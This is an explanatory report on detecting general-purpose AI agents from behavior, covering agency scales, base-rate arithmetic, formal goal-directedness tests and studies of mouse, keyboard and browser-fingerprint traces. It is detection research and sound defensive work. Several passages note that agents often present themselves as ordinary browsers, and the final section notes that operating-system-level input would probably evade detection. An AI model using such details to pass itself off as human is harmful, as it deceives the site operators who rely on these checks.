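# Telling general-purpose autonomous agents from scripted bots and ordinary automation by their behavior

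## What has to be told apart

A general-purpose autonomous agent ("agent" for short) is software that chooses its own steps toward goals of many kinds, with little human direction. The agents in wide use in 2026 run on large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of it. Other software connects the model to a web browser, a file store or an online account. In *FP-Agent*, Wang and Vekaria (2026) had seven such products book flights, shop and take part in a forum. Older automation does much of the same work by following steps that a programmer wrote beforehand. Companies have used it for decades to copy web pages, move invoices between office systems or trade shares.

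An outside observer sees activity but not the software that produces it. A web server receives a page request, a network address and whatever the requesting program discloses about itself. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, points out in *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) that a site's operator usually cannot know whether the response will be displayed to one person or archived and indexed by a program. An analyst of market records sees orders and cancellations, and a forum moderator sees posts.

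Website operators already sort their visitors to separate attacks from ordinary traffic, manage load, stop bulk copying of data, limit advertising fraud and prevent fake accounts. For most of these purposes, as Cloudflare argues, what a visitor does matters more than whether it is a bot or a person, because operators welcome some bots and want to keep some people out.

Legislators have also taken up the issue, so far mainly through disclosure rules. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) would forbid running an undisclosed bot in a way likely to burden a website, and passing a bot off as a human user in connection with generative AI, with civil penalties of up to $53,000 per violation. Its definition of "bot" covers both crawlers and AI agents. The bill still had to pass committee and both chambers when MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots*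 described it. In August 2026 a US appeals court lifted an order that had kept Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in AI assistant, from operating on Amazon's site. According to *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Shopping Agent* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026), the court reasoned that the assistant is a tool, not a person who could "access" a computer under the federal anti-hacking statute. If that reading holds, sites that want to keep agents out will have one fewer legal means of doing so, which makes recognizing agents more important.

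*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) cites Mitchell and colleagues, who argue against developing fully autonomous agents at all. A government that agreed might allow AI tools, such as chatbots and translation software, but forbid autonomous agents. It would then need to find undeclared agents, and voluntary disclosure would not help much. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covered 30 widely used products as they stood at the end of 2025 and found no documented practice of default disclosure for 21 of them. Six presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically so that sites could verify where they came from.

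### Six kinds of actor

An actor, here, is whatever the observer is trying to classify: a session, an account, or several accounts that seem to have one controller.

A scraper downloads pages and extracts data from them. Someone who wants a competitor's prices writes a rule telling the scraper to fetch each page in the product list and save the number in the price field. If the shop renames that field, the scraper saves nothing, or the wrong number, until a programmer changes the rule. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) used three well-known crawling programs, Nutch, Heritrix and Scrapy, as a baseline for comparing agents.

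Robotic process automation, or RPA, repeats fixed office procedures through the same screens a worker would use. In an accounts department, an RPA program might open each emailed invoice, copy the supplier, date and amount into the accounting system, and press "save". Because it clicks and types, its log entries can look a lot like a clerk's.

Scripted bots, such as scrapers and trading scripts, are programs that follow steps fixed in advance. A simple trading script buys a share when its 50-day average price rises above its 200-day average and sells when the 50-day average falls below. It may run unattended for months. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) uses an automated trading system to illustrate the lowest grade of autonomy. Such a system works within strict parameters, and when it meets a known problem, such as unusual volatility,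 it halts or falls back on limits its designers set in advance.

In a fixed workflow with a language model, the model carries out one or more steps of a scripted sequence. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, gives an example from customer service. A model labels each incoming message as a general question, a refund request or a technical problem, and ordinary code then passes the message to the matching process, chosen from a set that a programmer wrote in advance. Each process may have its own instructions and tools.

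An agent gets a goal and works out the steps as it goes. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) set up shopping tasks on a test website, such as choosing a USB drive or a wireless mouse within limits on price and features. Its scripted bots followed predefined rules, while its agents used language models to interpret the page and choose the next action. An agent might try one search term, find the results too expensive, sort by price, then open two product pages and compare them.

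The human shopper does something similar with a mouse and keyboard, but less regularly, and may pause partway through. People also use automation themselves. Cloudflare mentions a concert-goer who automates a ticket purchase for the moment sales open at night, and a visually impaired user whose screen reader changes how the browser behaves. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, report that sessions on sites Cloudflare protects often shift from human to agent and back, as when a shopper browses in person and leaves the checkout to an assistant. A single label for a whole session can therefore be wrong for part of it.

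### The loop and the harness

An agent works in a loop: it observes, chooses an action, acts and observes again. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the appeals court's description of one turn of this loop in the Comet case. When a user asks for an item on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The browser carries them out, the page changes, and the next screenshot starts another turn. The loop ends when the task is complete or when it reaches a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of turns, which Anthropic describes as common.

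A scraper and an agent both work in a loop of reading a page, acting and reading the next, but they choose their actions differently. Suppose a pop-up about delivery covers an online shop's "buy" button. A script will click where the button was unless its programmer foresaw the pop-up. An agent chooses its next step based on how its model interprets the page, so it can close the pop-up even if no one told it about pop-ups. Anthropic's developer guide *Building Effective AI Agents* lists recovery from errors and persistence toward the goal among the abilities that make agents powerful.

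The harness is the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. In Comet, it includes the code that takes the screenshot, sends it off and operates the browser. The distinction between model and harness matters to an observer because agents with the same model can have different harnesses and so leave quite different traces. Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues documented rely on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini), but they act through very different tools. Some click on web pages, some type commands in a terminal, and some update customer records through a direct connection.

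A browser-control tool will carry out a click whether a model or a fixed script sent the command. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, bots and agents that used the same tools had identical network fingerprints, which are compact descriptions of how a program opens a connection and formats its requests. Such a fingerprint is an execution artifact, meaning a trace left by the tool that carries out an action, regardless of who or what chose the action. Execution artifacts may reveal automation, but they aren't enough on their own to identify an agent.

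### A matter of degree

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe AI systems along four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5.

- **Autonomy** (A) is the capacity to act without external direction or control. At A.1 a system performs a single automated task, at A.3 it does most tasks alone but needs input for critical decisions, and at A.5 it needs no oversight.
- **Efficacy** (E) is the power to perceive and change an environment. The level combines how much the system can change with how consequential the environment is, so that limited power over physical objects ranks as high as intermediate power exercised through people (both E.3).
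- **Goal complexity** (GC) runs from one goal pursued directly (GC.1), through breaking a goal into subgoals (GC.3), to generating goals without bound and interpreting vague ones (GC.5).
- **Generality** (G) runs from a single specialty (G.1) to the whole range of human cognitive tasks (G.5).

They rated four systems themselves, including the chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 and the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools attached. The other rows below are rough estimates on the same scales.

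| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price scraper | A.1 | E.0 | GC.1 | G.1 |
| RPA for invoices | A.1 | E.2 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| Trading script | A.1 | E.3 | GC.1 | G.1 |
| Fixed workflow for customer messages | A.2 | E.2 | GC.2 | G.2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |

The table has no row for a human shopper because the scales are for AI systems, and the top of the generality scale is defined by comparison with human abilities. The efficacy figures are the least precise. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated, mediated and physical environments, and software that places orders or edits records directly fits none of them well, since "mediated" means that the system affects the world through people. Still, a trading script that moves millions of dollars has effects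 as large as those of many agents, so a large effect is poor evidence of an agent.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have in mind autonomous systems that determine a sequence of actions as well as execute it, and they contrast acting independently with merely executing a predefined workflow. On that reading, a script scores low on autonomy however long it runs unattended, although someone could argue that one that has traded alone for a year belongs at A.4, the level at which a system performs all tasks alone in certain circumstances. General-purpose agents differ from scripts mainly in goal complexity and generality, which are hard to see in a single short visit.

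A system's profile also depends on its harness and settings. The same model may answer questions in a chat window or operate a browser. Staufer and colleagues used a different scale of autonomy, from L1, where the user directs, to L5, where the user only watches. They placed ChatGPT Agent, which asks for approval before a checkout, at L2 to L4, and Comet, which proceeds without asking once a task has begun, at L4 to L5.

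Fixed workflows that include a language model are hard to classify because they fall between scripts and agents. Thirteen of the 30 products in the same index are enterprise platforms, on which a business typically draws a flowchart and places a model with some freedom of action inside one or more of the boxes. In HubSpot's Breeze, for example, users fill in templates, and the result can then run by itself whenever a record changes. Such a system follows a script overall but may choose its own tools for several steps inside one box. Anthropic describes another intermediate design, in which a central model decides on the subtasks and hands them to other models. There is no obvious point along this range at which a workflow becomes an agent. Even a rigid workflow can write fluent replies and pause while a model computes, so a marker that detects language models will flag it too.

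### What people mean by "agent"

The way people use the word "agent" is not much help, because they apply it to different kinds of system. Bent complains that the term has lost its value for research and policy, and cites two papers from one prominent conference. The "agents" in one were language models linked together to make medical decisions, and those in the other were systems that learned games such as hide-and-seek by trial and error. Anthropic reserves the word for systems in which a model directs its own process, while the technology outlet VentureBeat applied it to software that performs specific business tasks using generative AI. Wooldridge and Jennings warned in 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise term". Willison, in *Building effective agents*, objects mainly that most people who use the word assume everyone else shares their definition. Singapore's governance framework of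 January 2026, quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), acknowledges that there is no consensus on what defines an agent.

Bent proposes three minimum criteria for an agent. The system must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment. It must pursue goals through several planned steps, adapting them to circumstances. And it must keep and update some representation of the state of its environment that persists between interactions. These criteria exclude simple chatbots and image classifiers, but they are far too broad for picking out general-purpose agents, since Bent counts even an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner as an agent, with a low score on most dimensions.

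Staufer and colleagues used stricter, practical checks for their index. A product had to be able to reliably make at least three tool calls in a row on its own, accept a high-level task without step-by-step instructions, have write access to a computer, choose among tools, and cope with vague instructions and new tasks. These criteria come much closer to describing general-purpose autonomous agents. But the checks rely on documentation, demos and accounts with the product, and an outside observer needs a test that works on behavior alone.

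### Counting hits and false alarms

A marker is an observable behavior offered as evidence that an actor is an agent. Suppose a site has 1,000 visitors in a day: 900 people, 80 scripted bots and 20 agents. A marker flags 67 of them, including 18 agents, 40 scripted bots and 9 people. These counts are invented, and the share of agents on a real site may be quite different. Five terms describe the result.

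| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of agents among all actors | 20 of 1,000, or 2% |
| Sensitivity | share of agents that the marker flags | 18 of 20, or 90% |
| False-positive rate | share of non-agents that the marker flags | 49 of 980, or 5% |
| Precision | share of flagged actors that are agents | 18 of 67, or about 27% |
| Likelihood ratio | how many times more probable the observation is for an agent than for a named alternative | 90 against people, 1.8 against scripted bots |

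Non-agents outnumber agents 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them can produce more false flags than correct ones. If a marker catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 5% of non-agents, nearly three of every four visitors it flags are not agents.

An analyst who reports a likelihood ratio has to state which alternative it compares agents with. The marker flags 90% of agents and 1% of people, so the ratio for agents against people is 90. It also flags 50% of scripted bots, so the ratio for agents against scripted bots is only 1.8. Multiplying each ratio by the odds before the observation gives the odds after it. The odds of agents to people start at 20 to 900, or 1 to 45, and rise to 2 to 1 among flagged visitors. The odds of agents to scripted bots start at 1 to 4 and rise only to 0.45 to 1, so flagged scripted bots still outnumber flagged agents by more than two to one.

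This marker may be enough for a site that only needs to know whether a visitor is human, but not for someone looking for agents. Much existing detection is built to separate humans from bots. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) tested detectors of this kind on agents. Two of the more sophisticated ones misclassified 39.1% and 34.5% of the agents as human. A simpler one caught every agent, but it relied on coincidental features such as missing scroll events, which the paper describes as brittle. Even a detector with a perfect score on this test would not distinguish agents from scripts.

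The same caution applies to Wang and Vekaria's method, which detected all seven of their agents, while Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught one. They compared agents with humans and with each other, so the result does not show how often the method would flag an ordinary script as an agent. *Proof-of-Agentness* did include scripts, some of which posed as agents by using the same browser tools. One of its trained classifiers labelled 47 bot visits as agents, another labelled 46 as agents, and a third labelled seven agent visits as bots.

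## Choosing a test of agency that an outside observer can apply

Classifiers like those in *Proof-of-Agentness* learn from labelled visits and classify new visits by their similarity to them. They don't need a definition of an agent to do this, so they may fail on a new agent product or on a script written to look like an agent. A test based on the definition of an agent would be less likely to fail in these cases, and researchers have formally proposed two such tests.

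Both draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we predict its behavior from its construction and the laws of nature. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and expect it to act on its desires, given its beliefs. Newton's laws are the easier way to predict how a stone will fall, but it usually helps to ask what an animal wants when predicting what it will do. Dennett holds that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior.

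### Comparing two predictions

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn". They describe an "agent" by the goal it pursues, and derive its actions from the goal. Then they work out how probable the observed actions would be under each description. If y stands for the system's actions and x for its inputs, the probability that it is an agent is

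P(agent | y, x) = M_g(y | x) / [M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x)]

Here M_g is the probability of those actions averaged over all the agents under consideration, and M_d is the same average for devices. The formula assumes even prior odds. An analyst who knows the base rate can instead multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio M_g / M_d.

The researchers tried this on a small grid in which a triangle moves among walls and four colored balloons. A device's next move depends only on its last move and the kind of cell it faces, which makes 24 possible contexts. The device model learns from the record which move tends to follow each context, so it predicts well when the same context keeps producing the same move. The agent model has four possible goals, one for each balloon. For each goal, they computed the best moves from every square and assumed that the agent makes a best move with probability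 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, so that a single mistake would not rule out an agent. They then averaged over the goals and values of ε.

When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves were about 940 times as probable under the agent model as under the device model. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, they were more than 200 million times as probable under the device model. A trip to the blue balloon that took 66 steps, where 36 would have been enough, still looked like the work of an agent because the balloon was hard to reach. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward another, the agent model fitted better only if the researchers allowed for changes of goal. An analyst with too rigid an idea of what visitors want could likewise mistake an agent for a script.

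MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, developed a graded score on similar principles. A mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, one that always does so scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. In their experiments, the score for the stated goal fell as they made it easier to reach, because more kinds of behavior then succeed by accident. By the same reasoning, a visitor who completes an easy purchase gives very little evidence of pursuing a goal.

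An observer can apply Orseau and colleagues' comparison to a passive record of behavior if they know what the actor could see and which actions would have served each goal. An online shop has this information for purchases on its own site, but hardly any observer would have it for an open-ended task spread over many sites.

### Changing what an action leads to

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy, the rule it uses to turn information into action, if its actions had different effects on the world. They object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks it as well as one chosen for the purpose, so it might pass as an agent, even though it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. They also note that a goal cannot compress a record that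 is already very short, such as one yes-or-no choice.

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse that stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter then puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will start going left once it has had enough trials to notice. Kenton and colleagues add a control in which the mouse's choice has no effect on where it ends up. Moving the cheese should then no longer change the choice. A mouse that still reacted would be doing so for some reason other than getting the cheese.

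Applying this definition requires intervention because it concerns what the system would do under conditions that the record may not contain. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that knows exactly how well each treatment works for its usual patients. The AI might be using either of two models of the world, both consistent with everything an observer has seen. But the two models favor different treatments for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure, and an observer could not learn which treatment the AI will choose for them by watching it treat its usual patients. Bellot and colleagues also show that passive data can sometimes rule out particular decisions.

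The observer should also make the change at random. In LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, randomization allows the researchers to attribute a difference in response to the intervention. A shop that changes its discounts for everyone on the first day of the holidays can't tell whether buyers are responding to the discounts or to the holidays. Showing the new discounts to a random half of sessions would let it separate the two effects. An outsider who only watches may still learn something when a shop changes its prices for its own reasons, but has to rule out coincidences like the holidays.

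### Two buyers with the same record

Suppose an online shop sells printer toner for $60 on most days and $45 on sale days. One office runs a script that buys a cartridge whenever the listed price is below $50. Another has told an agent to keep the office stocked with toner and find the best deal. Over 30 days, the shop holds six sale days, and the script and the agent each buy toner on all six and on no other days.

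A device model has two contexts, prices of $60 and $45, and two actions, buying and not buying. In each context it starts at even odds and gives an action a higher probability each time it is repeated, so n identical choices in a row have probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, which comes to 1/(n + 1). The 24 ordinary days have probability 1/25 and the six sale days 1/7, so the whole record has probability 1/175. Under an agent model with the single goal of paying as little as possible, the buyer took the best action 30 times in a row, which has probability 1/31. The formula then gives a probability of 175/206, or 85%, that the buyer is an agent.

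Both buyers get 85% because they left the same record. That figure depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions. If there are ten equally likely goals and only one fits the purchases, the probability of the record under the agent model drops to 1/310, and the 85% drops to 36%.

Now the shop changes how discounts work. The listed price stays at $60, but on some days a coupon beside it takes $15 off at checkout. The script stops buying because the price it checks never falls below $50. The agent reads the coupon, works out that the toner will cost $45, and buys. The shop can also list the toner at $45 and add a $20 delivery charge at checkout. The script then pays $65, while a competent agent waits. In both cases, the buyer's goal stays the same and only the relation between the listed price and the amount paid changes.

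As a control, the shop could move the price to another part of the page without changing it. This may break the script, but the agent should carry on as before. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used controls of this kind in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They reflected, rotated and transposed the grids a language model had to cross, which kept the task equally difficult, and found no significant change in its performance.

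The analyst also has to check that the reaction to a coupon brings the cost down. A script that crashed whenever a coupon appeared would react to coupons as sharply as the agent does. LuValle and colleagues built controllers that transmit the same amount of information from input to output, yet one succeeds at its task and the other fails.

### Objections and replies

An agent's behavior may not reveal what it can do. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, note that the best player at a poker table may lose because of bad cards. An agent might miss the coupon because it appeared as an image that the harness did not pass on, or because its user had forbidden coupons. Arghal and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B made fewer optimal moves as the grids grew larger and the walls denser, though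 its goal had not changed. It also picked up a useless key in 17% of runs. An observer could mistake either behavior for the absence of a goal.

Their remedy is to examine the model's internal activity as well. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) likewise starts from a system's internal dynamics and checks whether they are consistent with beliefs and a goal. An outside observer can't see inside the system, but can give failures less weight than successes. Suppose that 70% of agents and 2% of scripts respond correctly to the coupon. A correct response then multiplies the odds of an agent against a script by 35, while a failure divides them by only about three.

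The opposite mistake is to find agency where there is very little. A thermostat adjusts its output to keep a room at a set temperature, which some accounts would count as agency. Orseau and colleagues consider it borderline, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the thermostat alone is not an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the replacement, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent.

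A script can also appear to adapt because a programmer has changed it. If a shop introduces coupons on Monday and the programmer updates the script on Tuesday, an observer who looks at the account's whole week will see adaptation. The analyst therefore needs to limit how long the account has to adapt, probably to minutes, though a person at the keyboard could still adapt that quickly.

Kenton and colleagues also exclude most policies produced by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), because these policies stop adapting when training ends. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed in use too, so someone could argue that the shopping agent fails the test because it merely applies one enormous fixed rule from page text to clicks. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that such a policy can be called adaptive or fixed,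 depending on which changes in behavior one counts. For detection, the useful choice is to count a new response to an unforeseen discount as adaptation.

A large enough script can imitate any finite record. For example, a list that reads "day 1, wait; day 2, buy" would reproduce the agent's purchases. Conversely, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves that for any deterministic behavior, there is some goal and environment for which it is the only optimal behavior. The goal may simply be to act in exactly that way. The paper calls this result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and names the approach of Orseau and colleagues as one that has to overcome it.

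Orseau and colleagues partly address this by giving longer descriptions less weight. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a bare list of 30 yes-or-no choices starts at about one in a billion. They admit that this has a limit, because a device description could include a complete program for running agents. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the length of that program. They also suggest penalizing long computations. MacDermott and colleagues address contrived goals by defining goals over outcomes and leaving out the system's own actions. For the toner buyers, a goal could then be "pay little" but not "press the button on these six days".

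Intervening also helps the observer, because a script's author must write its responses in advance and the shop can invent a new discount afterwards. Each unfamiliar change that the buyer handles well makes it less plausible that the buyer is a script, but such tests never quite rule out a script with a very large stock of answers.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a chosen model fits a system. They argue, in part, that behavior rarely reveals how specific a goal is. For example, the toner buyer might want the cheapest toner anywhere, the cheapest in this shop, or any toner under $50.

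Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system is an agent depends on how one chooses a boundary around it, a way to decide whether it is the source of its actions, a standard for meaningful goals and a standard for adaptation. Without a standard for meaningful goals, even a broken thermostat stuck at 20°C would have the goal of 20°C. Kagan and colleagues reply that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. They would instead look for internal rules that change as a result of the system's own activity.

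An analyst can leave that dispute open. The choice of frame affects whether a session counts as an agent, but not whether it bought toner after the coupon appeared. The shop can fix the frame before it looks at any results by defining the actor as a single session, the goal as a lower total cost, and adaptation as a suitable change in purchases within ten minutes. If it applies this frame to every visitor, it can measure how often the test is wrong, although the error rates will hold only for that frame.

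### Four kinds of evidence

A perfect result on the coupon test would not identify a general-purpose autonomous agent, because a human shopper or a narrow purchasing program that always computes the final cost would also pass. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes agentic systems as persistent, autonomous, goal-directed and able to work in open environments, and notes that each property has precedents in earlier systems. The novelty is their combination in one general-purpose system. An observer also needs to distinguish four kinds of evidence.

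| Evidence of | What the observer has to show | Who else may show it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Software carried out the actions | A scraper or an RPA program |
| Language-model use | A language model interpreted or wrote text | A fixed workflow that answers customers; a person who pastes in a chatbot's reply |
| Adaptive goal pursuit | The actor changed its actions to keep reaching a goal when their effects changed | A human shopper; a program that learns to bid in one kind of auction |
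| Generality | The actor can pursue goals of many kinds | A person; to a casual observer, an account that runs dozens of separate scripts |

None of these implies all the others. Orseau and colleagues mention the part of the go program AlphaGo that proposes moves. "It wants to win" is by far the simplest description of its play, but it does not use language and can only play go. Measuring generality requires a record of several different tasks, so a single purchase is not enough.

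The definition of a general-purpose autonomous agent implies automation, adaptive goal pursuit and generality, but not language-model use. Language-model use counts as evidence because the agents in wide use today run on such models, and it would be much weaker evidence if ordinary office software routinely used them too.

A session can pass from a person to software, so the signs of adaptation and automation also have to come from the same part of it. A shopper who notices the coupon and then lets a script fill in the checkout form leaves both, with no agent involved. The analyst would need signs of automation in the actions that responded to the coupon.

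## Reading mouse, keyboard and page traces

Signs of automation are the easiest of these four kinds of evidence to look for, because a website can check every visit without changing anything its visitors see. Several research groups have started with them, recording how the pointer moves, how text is entered into a form and what information the browser exposes.

### What a page can record

A web page can include a script, a small program that runs in the visitor's browser. The browser generates an "event" whenever something happens on the page, and the script logs these events with their times. Pressing a key produces one event, and releasing it produces another. Moving the mouse produces a long stream of events, each with the pointer's position. The script in *Whose Agent Are You?* recorded the position at most once every 16 milliseconds, about as often as an ordinary screen refreshes, and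 usually sent its log when the visitor left the page.

When a person searches a shopping site for "usb", the log might show forty pointer positions along a curved path to the search box, a mouse press lasting a tenth of a second, and three keystrokes at uneven intervals. When a program does the same search, the log might show only a click in the exact center of the box and a field that changed from empty to "usb" all at once.

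The script can also read attributes of the browser and computer, such as screen size, time zone, installed fonts and the number of processor cores. Together, these attributes make up a browser fingerprint. One of them, navigator.webdriver, is a flag that a browser sets when automation software controls it. The server already has the visitor's network address and network fingerprint before the script starts.

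To build a classifier, an analyst collects sessions from known visitors, labels them by visitor type, and reduces each log to a row of numbers called features, such as the average time between keystrokes or the number of pointer events per click. A training program then searches for rules that separate the labelled rows. A decision tree, for example, might first split sessions by whether the pointer moved before a click, then split each group by typing speed, and continue until most sessions in a branch have the same label. XGBoost and random forests, which several of these studies used, combine many such trees. The analyst tests the result on labelled sessions kept out of training.

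Researchers often report that result as an F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

A detector with 90% precision and 60% sensitivity has an F1 score of 0.72. A detector scores 1 only if it catches every agent with no false alarms. When there are several classes, researchers compute F1 for each class and average the results. F1 depends on the base rate because precision does.

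### Seven agents and 56 people

Wang and Vekaria gave every visitor to their test website a separate secret address, so they knew which visitor had produced each log. Each of the seven products they tested made 1,000 runs, divided among the flight, shopping and forum tasks, and 56 undergraduates supplied 546 runs on their own computers. The researchers computed 418 features from browser attributes and 50 from behavior, trained an XGBoost classifier on 80% of the runs and tested it on the rest. The classifier labeled each run as one of the seven products or as a person.

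It reached an F1 of 0.82 with browser attributes alone and 0.999 with behavior alone. The browser attributes did worse mainly because three of the products, OpenAI's Atlas browser, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome, had the same fingerprint when they ran on the same Mac. No student shared a fingerprint with an agent, but the researchers warn against reading much into this, since the students used their own machines. An agent that runs in its user's browser may well have the same fingerprint as the user.

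Typing was among the most informative kinds of behavior.

| Product | How text got into a field | Average time between keys | Average time a key stayed down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | Key by key | 5.3 ms | 10.2 ms |
| Skyvern | Key by key, but only the last 20 characters of a longer text | 9.5 ms | 11.3 ms |
| Manus | Key by key | 1.4 ms | 52.9 ms |
| Claude for Chrome | Filled in directly, or key by key if told to type | under 1 ms | under 1 ms |
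| ChatGPT Agent | Pasted with Ctrl+V | – | 66.6 ms (for the shortcut) |
| Atlas and Comet | Pasted by a program, without the usual shortcut | – | – |

A person who types 60 words a minute presses a key about every 200 milliseconds. Manus, the slowest of these agents at typing, took about 54 milliseconds per key, counting both the press and the gap before the next one, which is nearly four times as fast. The students' timing also varied much more than the agents', and they often pressed the next key before releasing the last. ChatGPT Agent's browser sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac, but the agent still pressed Ctrl+V to paste instead of the Mac shortcut, Cmd+V.

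Two of the products are open source, so Wang and Vekaria could compare their measurements with the code. Skyvern's code does enter all but the last 20 characters directly, then types the rest at intervals of 10 milliseconds. Browser Use's code waits 18 milliseconds between keys, yet the page recorded gaps of about 5 milliseconds. Wang and Vekaria think the browser briefly held back the keystrokes and processed them in bursts. If so, the same agent could appear to type at a different speed on a slower computer.

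The agents' pointers appeared directly at the target and clicked at once, whereas the students' pointers left continuous paths. When scrolling, Skyvern and Manus often jumped straight to the element they needed, probably because they had located it in the page's underlying code. Others, such as Comet, moved down the page in short bursts, as if looking at one screenful at a time. The students generally scrolled farther and for longer than the agents, but ChatGPT Agent exceeded them on both measures, so a rule that treated long scrolls as human would fail to detect it.

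The score of 0.999 comes from testing on the same products and tasks used in training. When Wang and Vekaria trained on two tasks and tested on the third, the F1 from behavior alone fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for shopping and 0.63 for flights. Adding browser attributes raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97. But those attributes largely reflected the machines the agents ran on, which were the same in training and testing, so the gain might be smaller on other people's computers.

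The classifier had no class for scripted bots, so it would have had to label a price-checking script as a person or one of the seven agents. Skyvern seems the most likely label for some scripts. It controls the browser through Playwright, a widely used automation library, and its instant scrolling is Playwright's default. A script that relied on the same default would scroll the same way.

### The tool behind the trace

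*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, a study from Munich, included a class for bots. Its agent data consisted of 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome through Playwright, on tasks such as filling in forms, logging in and reading several pages of Wikipedia. Its human data came from a public collection of mouse recordings from CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell humans from bots. Because real bot traffic with reliable labels is hard to obtain, the study simulated 5,000 bots by drawing feature values from probability distributions. Some of these bots produced no mouse or keyboard events, some moved the mouse in a simple way, and some imitated people.

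The researchers first trained four detectors only on humans and bots, then tested them on agents. Two of the detectors classified 39.1% and 34.5% of agents as human, and a third, a random forest, classified 30.0% as human. After the researchers retrained their classifiers with "agent" as a third class, the classifiers missed no agents in 30 test runs, which used three types of classifier on ten random splits of the data.

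To find the fewest features the classifier needed, the researchers then tried all 9,401 combinations of up to five of their 17 behavioral features. Every combination also included seven yes-or-no features, such as whether any keyboard events occurred. Two behavioral features were enough to detect every agent. One successful pair was the rate of mouse events and the share of clicks that followed a sudden jump of the pointer. With that pair, 99.4% of the sessions labelled as agents were agents. A separate search, which started with all 17 features and discarded them one at a time, ended with the rate of mouse events and the variation in how long clicks lasted. With that pair, the classifier never mislabelled a person or bot as an agent, but it still confused some bots with people. With one feature, the classifier also detected every agent, but only because it had learned to label every session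 as an agent.

The researchers expected agents to alternate between waiting for the model and acting in a burst, and they designed four features to capture this cycle. They discarded all four, and the classifier still caught every agent. They concluded that they were detecting the automation software rather than the model's reasoning, and they call the signal an execution artifact. Pauses may still help separate agents from scripts, which the next section covers.

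The artifact arises because a physical mouse reports a stream of positions as a hand moves it, and a scroll wheel reports how far it has turned, whereas Playwright can tell the browser to click a button on the page directly. The click then arrives with no movement before it, and the mouse button goes down and up within two milliseconds, with almost no variation between clicks. When the researchers made the agents' pointer movements and timing more humanlike, to varying degrees, the classifiers still caught every session. But all of those sessions used Playwright, and the researchers expect that agents which send mouse and keyboard input through the operating system would probably escape detection.

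The human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, who don't type or scroll, while the agents often did both. A classifier could therefore have learned to recognize the task instead of the visitor. To check, the researchers removed every feature related to typing or scrolling, and their classifiers still detected all the agents without false alarms.

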